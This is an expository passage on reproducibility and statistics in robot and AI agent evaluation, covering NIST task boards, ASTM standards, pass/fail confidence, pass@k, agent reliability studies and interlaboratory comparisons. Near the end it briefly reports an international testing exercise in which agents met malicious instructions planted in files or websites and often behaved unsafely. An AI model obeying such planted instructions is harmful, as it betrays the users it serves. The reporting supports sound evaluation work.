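Each board has two tests. In the disassembly test, the robot removes every part and puts it in a container. In the assembly test, it takes the parts from a kit and fits them to the board. Kimble awards points for partial completion and records time as a secondary measure. A robot earns some points for pushing a peg partway in and more for seating it fully. On Board 2, it earns points for each pulley it routes a belt around correctly. The scoring resembles that of the tool task for response robots.

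NIST's general test method for the boards is slightly different. Testers record a pass or a fail for each operation, along with the percentage of parts the robot installed or removed. They don't measure forces; doing so would require more expensive equipment, and forces often matter only once a robot is fast and reliable enough.

For every trial, testers place the board and the kit or container at random within the robot's reach, varying at least their position on the surface and their angle. Testers may not fasten anything down, so if the robot nudges the board while working, it has to notice and compensate. A team therefore can't program the robot to just repeat fixed movements. NIST adds that random placement makes the results of different trials more likely to be independent, which many statistical tests require. It recommends at least 30 trials.

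*Performance measures to benchmark the grasping, manipulation, and assembly of deformable objects* (Kimble, Albrecht and colleagues, 2022) is less strict. Its protocol lets testers use either fixed or random positions, depending on what the robot can do. It also allows manual programming after the clock has started, so the time spent programming counts towards the result. Two laboratories could both report using the NIST boards even though one robot was given the positions in advance and the other had to detect them. Their scores would not be comparable unless the laboratories reported which kind of placement they used.

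If a person helps the robot during a task-board trial, NIST voids the trial and has testers start it again, whereas the response-robot tests count outside help as a fault. Voiding the trial keeps human help out of the results, but it may also hide a failure, such as a jam that an engineer had to clear, because NIST doesn't ask testers to report how many trials they voided. A team could therefore overstate its robot's reliability without breaking any rule. Agent evaluations can have the same problem when someone stops a run that is going badly and restarts it. Publishing the number of discarded runs, with the reasons, would help in both cases.

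#### Human times as a yardstick

NIST chose many of the parts from published tables that list how long people take to handle and fit objects of different shapes, sizes and stiffness. A tester can add the times for each step to predict how long a person would need for the whole board. Kimble and colleagues predicted 22.28 seconds for the audio cable on Board 3, with 5.58 for handling, 7.08 for routing, 7.72 for dressing (arranging the cable along its route) and 1.90 for plugging it in.

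They compared these predictions with the times of three people, who each assembled the board ten times. The whole board took an average of 78.39 seconds, against a predicted 87.02, and the audio cable took 20.94 seconds. Of the individual parts, the flat cable had the largest gap, at 30.47 seconds against a predicted 36.

These figures give robot developers a rough target that doesn't depend on how good other robots are. The three people were colleagues working on the project, although initially unfamiliar with the tasks, and they may have become faster over ten attempts. The tables predicted the total to within about 10%, so they are probably good enough to tell whether a robot is close to human speed or several times slower.

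#### When the apparatus wears out

Repeated use changes the boards. Kimble lists the wear of threaded holes among the benchmark's limitations, notes that it affects performance, and asks whether testers use new boards. A worn hole might let a bolt go in more easily, or a damaged thread might make it jam. Either way, a robot tested after hundreds of others doesn't face quite the same task as the first did, and an apparent improvement from one year to the next could come partly from the board.

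Laboratories could limit the problem by replacing the board after a set number of uses or by occasionally rerunning a robot whose results they already know. Evaluators of agents avoid this kind of wear because each run can start from a fresh copy of the sandbox.

#### From NIST boards to ASTM standards

Many laboratories build their own task boards to suit their own products. ASTM's *WK87213* (2023) is a proposed practice for documenting these boards, including their dimensions and a full list of parts, so that others can compare them with the original design. ASTM's *New Test Method for Robotic Assembly Task Boards* (2023), numbered WK87214, is meant to standardize the test procedure and includes a scoring example.

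In May 2026, ASTM's *Subcommittee F45.05 on Grasping and Manipulation* still listed both the documentation practice and the test method as proposals. The practice had reached a ballot of the main committee, but the subcommittee listed no ballot for the test method. Laboratories may therefore have an agreed way to describe their boards before they have one for scoring robots on them.

### Writing down what testers cannot fix

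*Standard Test Method for Navigation* (2021), from ASTM's committee F45, describes how to test whether a driverless vehicle can find its way through a confined area. Testers can scale the area to the vehicle and mark its edges with physical barriers, lines on the floor or virtual walls in the vehicle's own map. They can also add obstacles or disrupt the vehicle's communications. This flexibility lets warehouse operators test the conditions they have, but it also means that two tests may have little in common. The committee therefore has separate practices for recording the surroundings, the obstacles and the vehicle.

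The current edition of ASTM's *Standard Practice for Documenting Environmental Conditions* (2025) covers robot arms and automatic machines as well as vehicles. Testers document the lighting, temperature, humidity, air quality, electrical interference, emissions from outside sensors, ground surface and boundaries. The standard defines categories for many of these conditions. For example, a floor counts as flat if its height varies by no more than 6 mm over 3 metres, and as moderately flat if it varies by up to 12 mm.

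Testers also record whether conditions vary. ASTM calls an environment static if it is similar throughout the test area, dynamic if it changes during the test, and transitional if one part of the area differs from another. For example, a cart that drives from a cold store into a warm hall is in a transitional environment. Testers should fill in a separate form for each set of conditions.

The categories can be imprecise. Gentle slopes run from 0 to 3% and the next level from 4 to 7%, so a slope of 3.5% doesn't clearly fit either. ASTM refers testers who need more detail to other standards with finer measurements of properties such as friction.

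ASTM's *Standard Practice for Describing Stationary Obstacles Utilized within A-UGV Test Methods* (2019) distinguishes a real object, such as an office chair, from an artifact that testers build for the test. Another laboratory can build the artifact from its description but may not be able to find the same chair. If damage changes an obstacle's shape, testers have to treat it as a new obstacle.

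Testers describe an obstacle by its physical properties rather than by how a particular robot senses it. ASTM gives the example of a wooden box with one flat black side. A vehicle that measures distance with laser light may have trouble detecting that side and could register the box as smaller than it is. A vehicle with different sensors might detect the side without trouble. The physical description works for both vehicles, and it will still be useful when someone invents another sensor.

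The third practice, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Recording the A-UGV Test Configuration* (2023), covers the industrial vehicle itself. Testers record all the applicable software and firmware versions, the limits on speed and acceleration, and the distances at which the vehicle reacts to an obstacle. They also save the map it used and answer a broad question about which other settings someone would need to recreate its behaviour. The practice makes no exception for subtle software changes, which ASTM's response-robot standards let testers disregard.

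This is a better model for AI agents. ASTM also identifies a problem that would apply to an agent with memory. Some vehicles update their maps as they drive, so an obstacle from one run may still be on the map in the next. The vehicle may then behave differently when the test is repeated, even if its software version hasn't changed.

Testers can sometimes control a condition that would otherwise vary. For example, heavy equipment passing a workbench can shake the part that a mobile manipulator (an arm on a moving base) is working on. ASTM (2024) reports that the committee has proposed a way to create such disturbances deliberately, for users in industries like aerospace that need great precision on large parts. The proposal, ASTM's *WK92144* (2024), includes an example apparatus covered by a provisional patent. The patent could make the test harder to copy than one that needs only lumber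 and plywood, and ASTM has invited suggestions for alternatives. As of May 2026, this too was still a proposal, with no ballot listed.

### How each approach changes a score

Suppose an assembly robot always succeeds when the task board is on its left but only 60% of the time when the board is on its right. A laboratory that always puts the board on the left will report 100%, and one that always puts it on the right will report 60%. Each will get the same result if it repeats its own test. Two laboratories that place the board on either side at random will both report about 80%, given enough trials, but a buyer won't be able to tell from either score that the robot is weaker on the right.

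If the laboratories also record where the board was in each trial, they can recover both the 100% and the 60%, so the approaches work well together. Records alone are weaker, because a laboratory that always happened to put the board on the left would have no other position to compare it with. Records also depend on someone guessing in advance which conditions matter.

Random placement also requires laboratories to agree on the range of positions. NIST defines this range as the space in which the robot can work dexterously. A robot with a longer reach may therefore face a wider variety of positions than a smaller one, so the same randomized test can differ in difficulty between robots.

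Agent evaluators could apply the same reasoning to each part of their tests. They can easily keep the contents of a sandbox identical between runs by copying the files. They could randomize details that shouldn't affect an agent's success, such as folder names, to check whether they do. If a company can change the model behind an online service without notice, outside testers may only be able to record the date and the version name they were given.

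## How many trials does a claim of reliability need?

A mediocre robot can cross a floor of ramps ten times in a row by luck. More repetitions make luck a less plausible explanation, but each one takes time. Robot testers therefore have to decide how often they are willing to pass a mediocre robot that got lucky, and agent evaluators face the same decision.

### The 80/80 rule

NIST prints the required number of repetitions on its response-robot test forms. To show 80% reliability with 80% confidence, a robot needs at least 10 repetitions with no faults, 20 with one fault or 30 with three. Reliability here means the robot's underlying chance of completing a repetition. A confidence of 80% means that a robot with 80% reliability would pass at most 20% of the time, and a less reliable one would pass less often.

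These probabilities come from the binomial distribution, which assumes that every repetition has the same chance of success and that none affects another. If that chance is p, the probability of exactly f faults in n repetitions is:

C(n, f) × (1 − p)^f × p^(n − f)

C(n, f) is the number of ways to choose which f of the n repetitions fail. At 80% reliability, the formula for ten clean repetitions reduces to 0.8^10, or about 0.107. For 20 repetitions with at most one fault, the probability is 0.0115 (no faults) plus 0.0576 (one fault), or about 0.069.

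| Repetitions | Most faults | Chance that an 80% reliable robot passes | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.107 | 89% |
| 20 | 1 | 0.069 | 93% |
| 30 | 3 | 0.123 | 88% |
| 20 | 2 (not allowed) | 0.206 | 79% |

The confidence figure describes the test, not the probability that a particular robot is good. If every robot that entered were poor, any that passed would have done so by luck.

*Pass-Fail Testing* (Gilliam, Leigh and colleagues, 2009) gives a formula for the smallest possible number of repetitions, all of them successful: log(1 − confidence) ÷ log(reliability), rounded up. For 80% reliability at 80% confidence, the answer is eight. NIST's minimum is ten, and its testers apply the three thresholds in sequence. They can stop after ten repetitions without a fault and move on to a harder setting of the apparatus. If there was a fault, they continue to 20 repetitions and, if necessary,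 to 30. A robot therefore has three chances to pass, and one that is exactly 80% reliable has a 0.195 probability of passing at some point, just inside the limit of 0.2. If testers could stop after eight successful repetitions and the other thresholds stayed the same, the probability would exceed the limit.

NIST doesn't give this calculation, so the close fit may be a coincidence. A sample form in its guide labels the same thresholds "80% / 85%". That label is correct for each of the three combinations on its own but too high for the sequence.

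Even a robot that is 90% reliable passes the sequence only about 70% of the time. To have a 95% chance of passing, a robot needs to be about 95% reliable.

Retries weaken the rule more, because NIST lets a developer attempt a test as often as it likes and withhold the bad results. Every trial after the first must run to 30 repetitions, but a robot that succeeds 80% of the time still has a 12% chance of passing each one. Over five trials, its chance of passing at least once is 52%. The sample form has a space for the trial number, and buyers should read it along with the result. Developers of AI agents who publish the best of several benchmark runs benefit from luck in the same way.

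NIST lets the sponsor of a test adjust both numbers in the 80/80 target to suit a mission that can tolerate more failures or fewer. Stricter targets require more repetitions, and 95% reliability with 95% confidence takes at least 59 without a failure.

### Putting a lower bound on success

A pass mark gives the same result to a robot that succeeds 30 times out of 30 and one that succeeds 27 times. For its assembly task boards, NIST instead has testers calculate a lower confidence bound, the lowest success rate reasonably compatible with the results. At 95% confidence, a robot whose true success rate was below the bound would have less than a 5% chance of doing as well as the tested robot.

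If all n attempts succeed, the bound is the success rate p for which p^n = 0.05. For 30 successes in 30 attempts, the bound is about 0.905, so testers can say with 95% confidence that the robot succeeds at least 90.5% of the time. Ten successes in ten attempts give a bound of 74%, slightly lower than the 76% for 27 successes in 30.

NIST's instructions for the task boards describe the result of this calculation as an "upper bound" and tell testers to find the minimum success rate that satisfies an inequality. A success rate of zero always satisfies it, so following the instructions literally would always give zero. Gilliam and colleagues, whose paper the instructions cite, take the maximum instead, which gives a lower bound on the true rate. If a robot succeeded in all 30 trials, a laboratory that trusted NIST's label could report that the robot succeeds at most 90.5% of the time, when 90.5%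 is the lower bound.

The same results can support a stronger claim with less confidence. In an example from Gilliam and colleagues, 29 correct results in 30 show a success rate above 85% with 95% confidence, above 90% with 81% confidence, or above 95% with 44% confidence. Anyone quoting a reliability figure therefore needs to quote the confidence too.

NIST advises running at least 30 trials on a task board, where a trial is one attempt at the whole board, mainly to help testers detect real differences between robots. NIST adds that the right number depends on how much the robot's performance varies, how good it has to be and what each attempt costs. Thirty can easily be too few. If one robot succeeds in 27 of 30 trials and another in 24, the difference could be chance, because two robots that were both 85% reliable would differ by three or more successes in over a third of such comparisons.

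### One task many times, or many tasks once

The same arithmetic applies to an agent. If it correctly creates the SSH keys from Harbor's tutorial in 30 out of 30 fresh sandboxes, the lower bound on its success rate is again 90.5%, but only for that task and configuration. If it instead succeeds at 30 different tasks, each run once, the bound applies to the wider set of tasks they came from. That assumes the tasks are a random sample, but benchmark authors usually select them.

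The two designs can also hide different problems. Suppose two agents each score 80% on a benchmark of 100 tasks. The first solves the same 80 tasks every time and always fails the remaining 20, while the second has an 80% chance of solving any given task. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) points out that accuracy alone can't distinguish such agents, although a user could plan around the first one's failures but not the second's. Running every task five times would distinguish them, because the first agent would succeed all five times on 80 tasks and the second on only about 33.

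NIST's draft treats the number of runs per task mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The Princeton researchers want repeated runs to be a basic requirement, because users need to know how consistent an agent is. Their argument is strongest for agents that will do the same job every day without supervision. Running each task in a large set once may be enough to rank two models by average ability if the gap between them is wide.

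### How much scores change between runs

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how wide that gap has to be. They used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which an agent fixes a reported problem in real software and automated tests check the repair. They tested three models, each in two scaffolds and at two temperature settings, for a total of 12 configurations. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks each next token (a word or part of a word). They ran each configuration ten times on all 500 tasks, making 60,000 attempts.

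The gap between a configuration's best and worst runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. DeepSWE-preview, a model trained for programming, averaged 34.4% in the R2E-Gym scaffold, but a developer who ran it once could have reported a score from 31.6% to 37.0%. Because the range tends to widen with more runs, the standard deviation is a better measure of variation. Its median across the configurations was 1.5 points.

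Scores varied at least as much at a temperature of 0 as at the models' recommended temperatures. At 0, a model should always pick the likeliest token and so produce the same output every time, but rounding differences in the computers running the models still changed the output. Setting the temperature to 0 also changed the performance being measured. In nano-agent, the researchers' own scaffold, DeepSWE-preview's average score fell from 31.4% to 20.4%.

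Small differences early in a run can lead to opposite outcomes. In one example, two runs of the model Qwen3-32B were identical for the first 93 tokens. Then one began to "search for" a piece of code and the other to "check" the source code. The first run looked in a single file and put its change in the wrong place, which broke the program. The second searched a whole directory and solved the task.

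Bjarnason and colleagues also calculate how many runs each agent needs before an evaluator can reliably detect an improvement:

runs per agent = 2 × ((1.96 + 0.84) × standard deviation ÷ improvement)²

The constants 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to a 5% risk of seeing a difference where there is none and an 80% chance of detecting a real one. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, detecting a 5-point improvement takes 2 runs per agent, a 2-point improvement takes 9, and a 1-point improvement takes 36. Each run covers all 500 tasks, so detecting a 1-point improvement takes 18,000 attempts per agent.

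All three models are well behind today's best, so these numbers may not apply to newer agents. Scores close to 100% also have less room to vary. If an agent solves 95% of 500 tasks on average, then under a binomial distribution its score has a standard deviation of at most about 1 point. But the gaps between the leading agents may be smaller too, and smaller gaps take more runs to detect.

Randomness matters much less when the differences are large. Devstral 2, the strongest of the three models, averaged 63.5% in nano-agent and 34.9% in R2E-Gym, a 29-point gap that chance can't plausibly explain. Rerunning the benchmark in only one scaffold would have given a precise score without showing how much that score depended on the scaffold.

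### Success in any attempt or in every attempt

Evaluators often summarise repeated runs in one of two ways. The first, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. The second, pass^k, is the chance that all k succeed. If an agent succeeds at a task with probability p, and the attempts are independent:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

Evaluators don't know p, so they estimate both measures by counting. Suppose an agent solves a task in 6 of 10 runs. The 10 runs form 45 possible pairs. Both runs succeed in 15 pairs, so the estimate of pass^2 is 33%. Both fail in 6 pairs, which leaves 39 with at least one success, so the estimate of pass@2 is 87%.

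DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym solved 34.4% of tasks on a single attempt. It solved 52.9% at least once in five attempts (pass@5) and 15.5% on all five (pass^5). Depending on the metric, the same agent could therefore appear to solve about half the benchmark or less than a sixth of it.

The right measure depends on whether anyone checks the work. If a programmer has a good set of tests, an agent can try five times and the programmer can keep whichever version passes, so pass@5 is a fair measure of the agent's usefulness. If an agent issues refunds with nobody watching, every mistake reaches a customer, so pass^5 is more informative. Like pass^5, the first step of the 80/80 rule, ten clean repetitions in a row, requires every attempt to succeed.

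Neither measure makes up for a poor configuration. Five attempts raised Devstral 2's success rate in R2E-Gym at temperature 0 from 35.4% to 60.3%, the largest gain in the study, but in nano-agent at the same temperature, the model solved 63.8% of tasks on a single attempt.

### Measuring reliability apart from accuracy

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) go beyond success rates and propose twelve measures of agent reliability, in four groups. They based the measures on what industries such as aviation and nuclear power expect of a reliable system.

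| Group | What they measured |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs of a task have the same outcome, use the same kinds of action, take them in the same order and cost about the same |
| Robustness | How much accuracy remains when tools fail, data formats change or someone rewords the instructions |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate, whether it is higher for successes than for failures, and a score that combines the two |
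| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the violations are |

The paper's measure of consistent outcomes is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of a task's runs that succeed. With five runs, a task scores 1 if all succeed or all fail, 0.36 if four succeed, and 0.04 if three succeed. The overall score is the average across tasks. Outside readers found a mistake in this calculation in an earlier version of the paper.

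The number of runs affects this score even if the agent stays the same. An agent that succeeds half the time at random should score 0, but it will average 0.2 with five runs and 0.1 with ten, because a few tasks will come out lopsided by chance. Evaluators should therefore compare these scores only between studies that used the same number of runs.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used GAIA, whose 165 tasks include web research and file handling, and τ-bench, which simulates an airline's customer service. Earlier research had found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, so they used only the other 26. Extra runs can't correct a wrong answer key, and an agent that is confidently right will look overconfident if the key marks it wrong.

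Accuracy rose steadily over the two years, but overall reliability improved only slightly, with more progress on τ-bench than on GAIA. Agents tended to use similar kinds of action from run to run but in a different order. Most coped well with tool failures, but some had trouble when an instruction was reworded. The newer models were better at estimating their overall success rate, but on GAIA they were no better at telling which tasks they had failed. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

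Consistency needs to be read alongside accuracy. According to Princeton University's *Claude 3 Haiku*, a results page for the study, that early model scored 0.761 for consistent outcomes on τ-bench but succeeded only 20.5% of the time. Its consistency came largely from repeated failure. Princeton University's *GPT-5.2* reports a much higher accuracy of 60.3% for the later model, but a barely higher consistency of 0.795.

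The finding that reliability lags behind accuracy is useful but provisional, because it depends on two benchmarks, each with one scaffold, and on an overall score that weights consistency, robustness and predictability equally. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that other choices are possible. A designer of brainstorming software, for instance, may want an agent to give different answers each time.

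### Where the binomial model breaks down

Engineers traditionally define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a given period under given conditions. Rabanser and colleagues argue that this definition doesn't yet transfer to agents, because nobody has agreed on what counts as a failure, what mix of tasks an agent will face or what conditions it will work in. The response-robot standards settle these questions by listing the faults and specifying the test apparatus. The resulting percentage is well defined, but it applies only to that apparatus.

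Even in a well-defined test, repetitions may not be independent. A robot does its 30 repetitions one after another with the same operator. A track that loosens on the 12th may cause faults on the 13th and 14th, and the operator may improve with practice or get tired. Starting each agent run in a fresh sandbox prevents some of these effects, but an outage at the model's provider can ruin 20 simultaneous runs. The binomial formula treats these as 20 independent failures, although they had one cause. Testers can reduce this problem by spreading the runs over several days and recording when each one happened.

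Tasks also differ in difficulty, which explains some of Bjarnason and colleagues' results. If DeepSWE-preview had a 34.4% chance of solving each task, its pass@5 would be about 88% and its pass^5 about 0.5%. The actual figures, 52.9% and 15.5%, are much closer together because the agent solves some tasks nearly every time and others almost never.

When tasks differ in difficulty, a benchmark score varies less between runs, but it can also look more precise than it is. DeepSWE-preview's score had a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, compared with about 2.1 if all the tasks had been equally hard. These figures imply that the choice of tasks adds roughly another 1.5 points of uncertainty when the score is used to predict performance on similar tasks outside the benchmark. Averaging ten runs would cut the run-to-run uncertainty to about 0.5 points, but only adding tasks would reduce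 the uncertainty from task choice.

Rare, severe failures are the hardest case. A count of passes and fails gives a misnamed folder the same weight as a deleted database. Rabanser and colleagues measure severity separately and leave safety out of their overall score, because an average could hide the catastrophes of an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes one in the other 1%. Their combined safety score can still mislead. GPT-5.2 scored 0.968 out of 1 on τ-bench because it broke rules in only about 5% of tasks. Those violations were, on average, nearly as serious as Claude 3 Haiku's (0.63 against 0.70, on a scale where 1 is the worst).

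Testing for such failures by repetition soon becomes impractical. Running τ-bench's 26 tasks five times each gives 130 runs. If none contained a severe failure, and if the runs were independent, an evaluator could say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate was below about 2.3%. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes 299 runs without a severe failure, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes 2,995. Aviation regulators aim for no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Gilliam and colleagues advise anyone with very strict requirements to look for an alternative to pass/fail testing. For an agent, that could mean removing its permission to delete the database.

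## Do different laboratories get the same result?

A laboratory can repeat a test to find out how much its own results vary, but not whether another laboratory would get the same average. A bug in a grader or unusually slippery ramps may push every result in the same direction. More runs in the same laboratory would then only give a more precise estimate of the wrong average. To find such errors, several laboratories have to run the same test on the same robot or agent and compare their results.

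### How an interlaboratory study works

Materials testers have an established procedure for checking whether different laboratories get the same result. ASTM's *Conducting an Interlaboratory Study to Determine the Precision of a Test Method* (E691, 2023) describes a study in which several laboratories each test the same materials a few times. A material can be anything with a measurable property. In ASTM's main example, eight laboratories each measure the glucose in five samples of blood serum, testing each sample three times.

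Before laboratories compare results, ASTM recommends that the test's developers deliberately vary conditions such as room temperature to learn which ones the written method has to control. The laboratories then practise the method, because many earlier studies turned out to be "essentially worthless" when participants didn't know it well enough. ASTM wants ordinary qualified laboratories, not only the best ones, because the study is meant to estimate how well results will agree in everyday use.

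Ideally, 30 or more laboratories take part in a study. ASTM doesn't accept a final estimate based on fewer than 6 laboratories, so a study should begin with at least 8 in case some drop out or perform badly. It should cover at least three materials with different levels of the property being measured. Three or four results per laboratory are usually enough for each material, because adding materials and laboratories is more useful than adding results.

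For each material, an analyst then makes these calculations:

1. Find the average and the standard deviation of each laboratory's results.
2. Square the laboratories' standard deviations, average the squares and take the square root. This is the repeatability standard deviation, s_r, which describes the variation within a typical laboratory.
3. Find the standard deviation of the laboratories' averages, s_x.
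4. Remove the part of that spread that comes from variation within laboratories. If each laboratory has n results, the variance between laboratories is s_L² = s_x² − s_r²/n. If the answer is negative, set it to zero.
5. Combine the two sources of variation into the reproducibility standard deviation, s_R = √(s_L² + s_r²).

The repeatability limit is about 2.8 times s_r. Two results from the same laboratory should differ by less than this about 95% of the time. The reproducibility limit is about 2.8 times s_R and applies in the same way to two results from different laboratories. The factor of 2.8 is 1.96 × √2, because 95% of values in a normal distribution lie within 1.96 standard deviations of the average, and the difference between two independent results has a standard deviation √2 times that of a single result.

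Analysts use two further statistics to look for laboratories with unusual results. The first, h, is the difference between a laboratory's average and the average of all the laboratories, divided by s_x. A large h means that the laboratory gets higher or lower results than the others. The second, k, is the laboratory's own standard deviation divided by s_r, so a large k means that its results are more scattered. ASTM publishes critical values for both, which depend on the number of laboratories.

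In the glucose study, one laboratory reported 138.50, 148.30 and 135.69 for the same sample. Its k was 2.41, above the critical value of 2.06. ASTM's recalculated figures imply that 148.30 should have been 138.30, so the cause was apparently a single wrong digit. This error raised the repeatability standard deviation for the sample from 1.54 to 2.75. ASTM tells analysts to check a suspected error with the laboratory before correcting it.

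### Three laboratories and one agent

Suppose that three laboratories each run the same agent four times on the same benchmark. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Laboratory | Average score | Standard deviation | h | k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 1.5 points | −0.87 | 1.00 |
| B | 62% | 1.5 points | −0.22 | 1.00 |
| C | 66% | 1.5 points | 1.09 | 1.00 |

Each laboratory's results have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, so the repeatability standard deviation is also 1.5. The three laboratories' averages have a standard deviation of 3.06 points, or a variance of 9.33. Subtracting 1.5²/4, or 0.56, leaves a variance of 8.77 between laboratories. The reproducibility standard deviation is therefore √(8.77 + 2.25), or about 3.3 points. The repeatability limit is 4.2 points and the reproducibility limit is 9.3.

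A laboratory would have reason to look for a cause if its score for this agent changed by 6 points from one day to the next, but a 6-point gap between two laboratories would be unremarkable. In this example, the same agent scored 60% at laboratory A and 66% at laboratory C, so a buyer who saw those scores for two different agents couldn't tell which agent was better.

More runs per laboratory would barely lower the reproducibility limit. If each laboratory reported the average of four runs instead of a single run, the limit would fall only from 9.3 to 8.6 points. Even with unlimited runs, it would still be about 8.3.

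Three laboratories are also too few to estimate the spread between laboratories reliably. If their averages follow a normal distribution, the observed spread of 3.06 points is compatible with a true spread of anywhere from 1.6 to 19 points. With eight laboratories and the same observed spread, the range would be 2.0 to 6.2. Three laboratories are also too few for the check for odd laboratories to detect much. With only three, h can't exceed 1.155, and the critical value is 1.15, so laboratory C would stand out only if A and B agreed almost exactly.

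### Have response-robot tests passed this check?

ASTM requires every test method to state both its repeatability and its reproducibility. However, ASTM (2021) tells its committees that a new method can report repeatability alone for up to five years if it states when reproducibility data are expected. An industry with fewer than six suitable laboratories should still do a study, because "some precision information is preferable to no precision information".

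Measurements of reproducibility for the response-robot tests are hard to find, and it is unclear whether any of the published standards reports a study across independent laboratories. Without such a study, the expectation that a robot would score the same in every laboratory rests on the detailed description of the apparatus.

Such a study is difficult with robots because a laboratory can't send out nearly identical samples, as it can by dividing a batch of serum. A single robot may wear out as it travels between laboratories, and two robots of the same model may not be identical. AI agents should be much easier to study. Any number of laboratories can download the same open-weight model (one whose developer has published the files needed to run it), check that their copies are identical and test it at the same time.

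### Ranking against a local baseline

Robot test results can change between laboratories even when both use the same model of arm. *RB2* (Dasari, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes four tasks run in two laboratories: pouring almonds into a cup, scooping from a bowl, unzipping a lunchbox and fitting blocks into a children's toy. The laboratories set up their cameras differently, and one mounted its arm on a pedestal while the other used a custom table. The results of the pouring experiment differed by 20% between the laboratories.

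If testers know that results typically shift by 20% between laboratories, they can still tell a very good robot from a very bad one, which is why ASTM measures this variation. Dasari and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that absolute scores are "meaningless" because nobody can reproduce a robotic set-up exactly. The two laboratories also differed on purpose, to represent the variety among research groups, so a tighter specification might have reduced the gap.

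Their remedy is still useful. The benchmark includes the tasks and working code for five existing methods. A researcher with a new method runs it alongside some of these baselines in the same laboratory and publishes a ranking. Methods can tie if the difference between them isn't statistically significant. A central repository combines the local rankings into a global one, which a new method joins only after a second research group has tested it.

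The same methods ranked at the top and bottom in both laboratories. The simplest method, which plans the whole movement from one camera image and uses no later images, came first or tied for first on every task. A method based on reinforcement learning always came last. The laboratories agreed less on the middle of the ranking, as the results for unzipping show.

| Method | Laboratory 1 | Laboratory 2 | Global |
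|---|---|---|---|
| Plans once from the first image | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Plans once, with smoother movements | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Looks again at every step | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Looks again at every step, with memory | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Reinforcement learning from recorded data | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The global ranking is odd given the local results. The method that looks again at every step came second in one laboratory and tied for first in the other, but it ranks fourth overall. The method with memory ties for first overall, although it did worse than that method in laboratory 1 and no better in laboratory 2. Combining rankings doesn't automatically make them more trustworthy, and readers should be able to see the local results too.

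Agent evaluators could also run a baseline agent next to each new one, which would take little more than extra computing time. Comparing the two would remove any error that affects both agents equally, such as a benchmark task with a wrong answer key, but not an error that affects one agent more than the other. In the SWE-bench experiments by Bjarnason and colleagues, Devstral 2 led DeepSWE-preview by about 32 points in one scaffold and by half a point in the other. If two laboratories had each used a different one of these scaffolds, they would have reported very different improvements over the same baseline.

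In *Towards Using Multiple Iterated, Reproduced, and Replicated Experiments with Robots (MIRRER)*, Norton and Flynn (2024) build on local ranking by defining how experiments in different laboratories relate to each other. A laboratory "reproduces" another laboratory's experiment if it tests the same system under the same conditions, and "replicates" it if it tests a different system under those conditions. A laboratory "iterates" if it changes either the system or the conditions of its own experiment.

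Suppose a laboratory wants to compare its new grasp planner, the software that decides how a robot should grip an object, with one from another laboratory. Norton and Flynn recommend testing both. Testing the other laboratory's planner provides a local baseline and shows whether the original result holds up elsewhere. In their example, three laboratories run two experiments each, which allows three checks of reproducibility, three comparisons between the planners, and seven checks of whether performance changes with different objects or lighting.

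MIRRER acknowledges several gaps in its proposal. It has no formal measure of reproducibility, although it suggests starting with the variance between results. ASTM's calculation would improve on this by separating the variation within laboratories from the variation between them. A baseline is also harder to share when it is hardware, such as a gripper that the second laboratory has to buy or build. Even with software, a new planner may require changes to the rest of the robot, and then the comparison no longer isolates the planner. Agent evaluators face the same problem when they have to adapt a scaffold to a new model.

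### What the AI institutes' joint tests found

Governments have tried something similar with AI. In November 2024, their AI safety institutes formed a network now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It has ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union, Japan and Kenya.

The closest they have come to an interlaboratory study was a pilot that autumn, which didn't involve agents. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes how the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested the open model Llama-3.1 405B. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the American institute reported 96.4%, the British 94.8% and the Singaporean 89.9%. All three showed the model eight worked examples first, and the American and Singaporean teams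 even used the same eight.

The institutes then shared their code and logs and found that they had extracted answers from the model's output in different ways and set different limits on its length. After the corrections, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%. The standard deviation of the three scores fell from 3.4 to 0.9 points.

The corrected scores show how closely laboratories can agree after comparing their code. The original scores better indicate how closely reports from laboratories that have never communicated would agree. But three laboratories and one model are well below ASTM's minimum, so neither set of scores gives a reliable estimate of reproducibility.

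On a reading test called SQuAD2.0, the institutes deliberately used different prompts, and their scores ranged from 73.3 to 82.7. The American team scored highest after spending extra time optimising its prompts. The gap mostly reflects how hard each team tried to raise the model's score, rather than an error by any of them.

#### The third exercise

The network moved on to testing agents in its third joint exercise. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* announced the results in July 2025. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) give the details in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, but anonymise the models.

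| Part | Who ran the main tests | Agents tested | What other members did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud and leaks of sensitive information | Singapore | Model A (larger, closed) and Model B (smaller, open) | Translated tasks, judged the results, ran extra tests |
| Cybersecurity | United Kingdom, EU AI Office, Australia | Models E and F (both open) | Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped with the analysis |

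The fraud and leakage tests gave the agents 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were harmful requests, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless, but a file or website contained malicious instructions. Model A behaved safely in about 46% of tasks on average and Model B in about 23%. Two other models judged the agents' behaviour, and their verdicts differed from those of the human judges in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the judge and the language.

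These scores can't show whether laboratories agree, because Singapore ran all the main tests, once for each combination of model and language. Differences between languages could come from the model, the translation or the people judging the results. Some judges, for example, were more willing than others to mark an attempt as impossible to assess.

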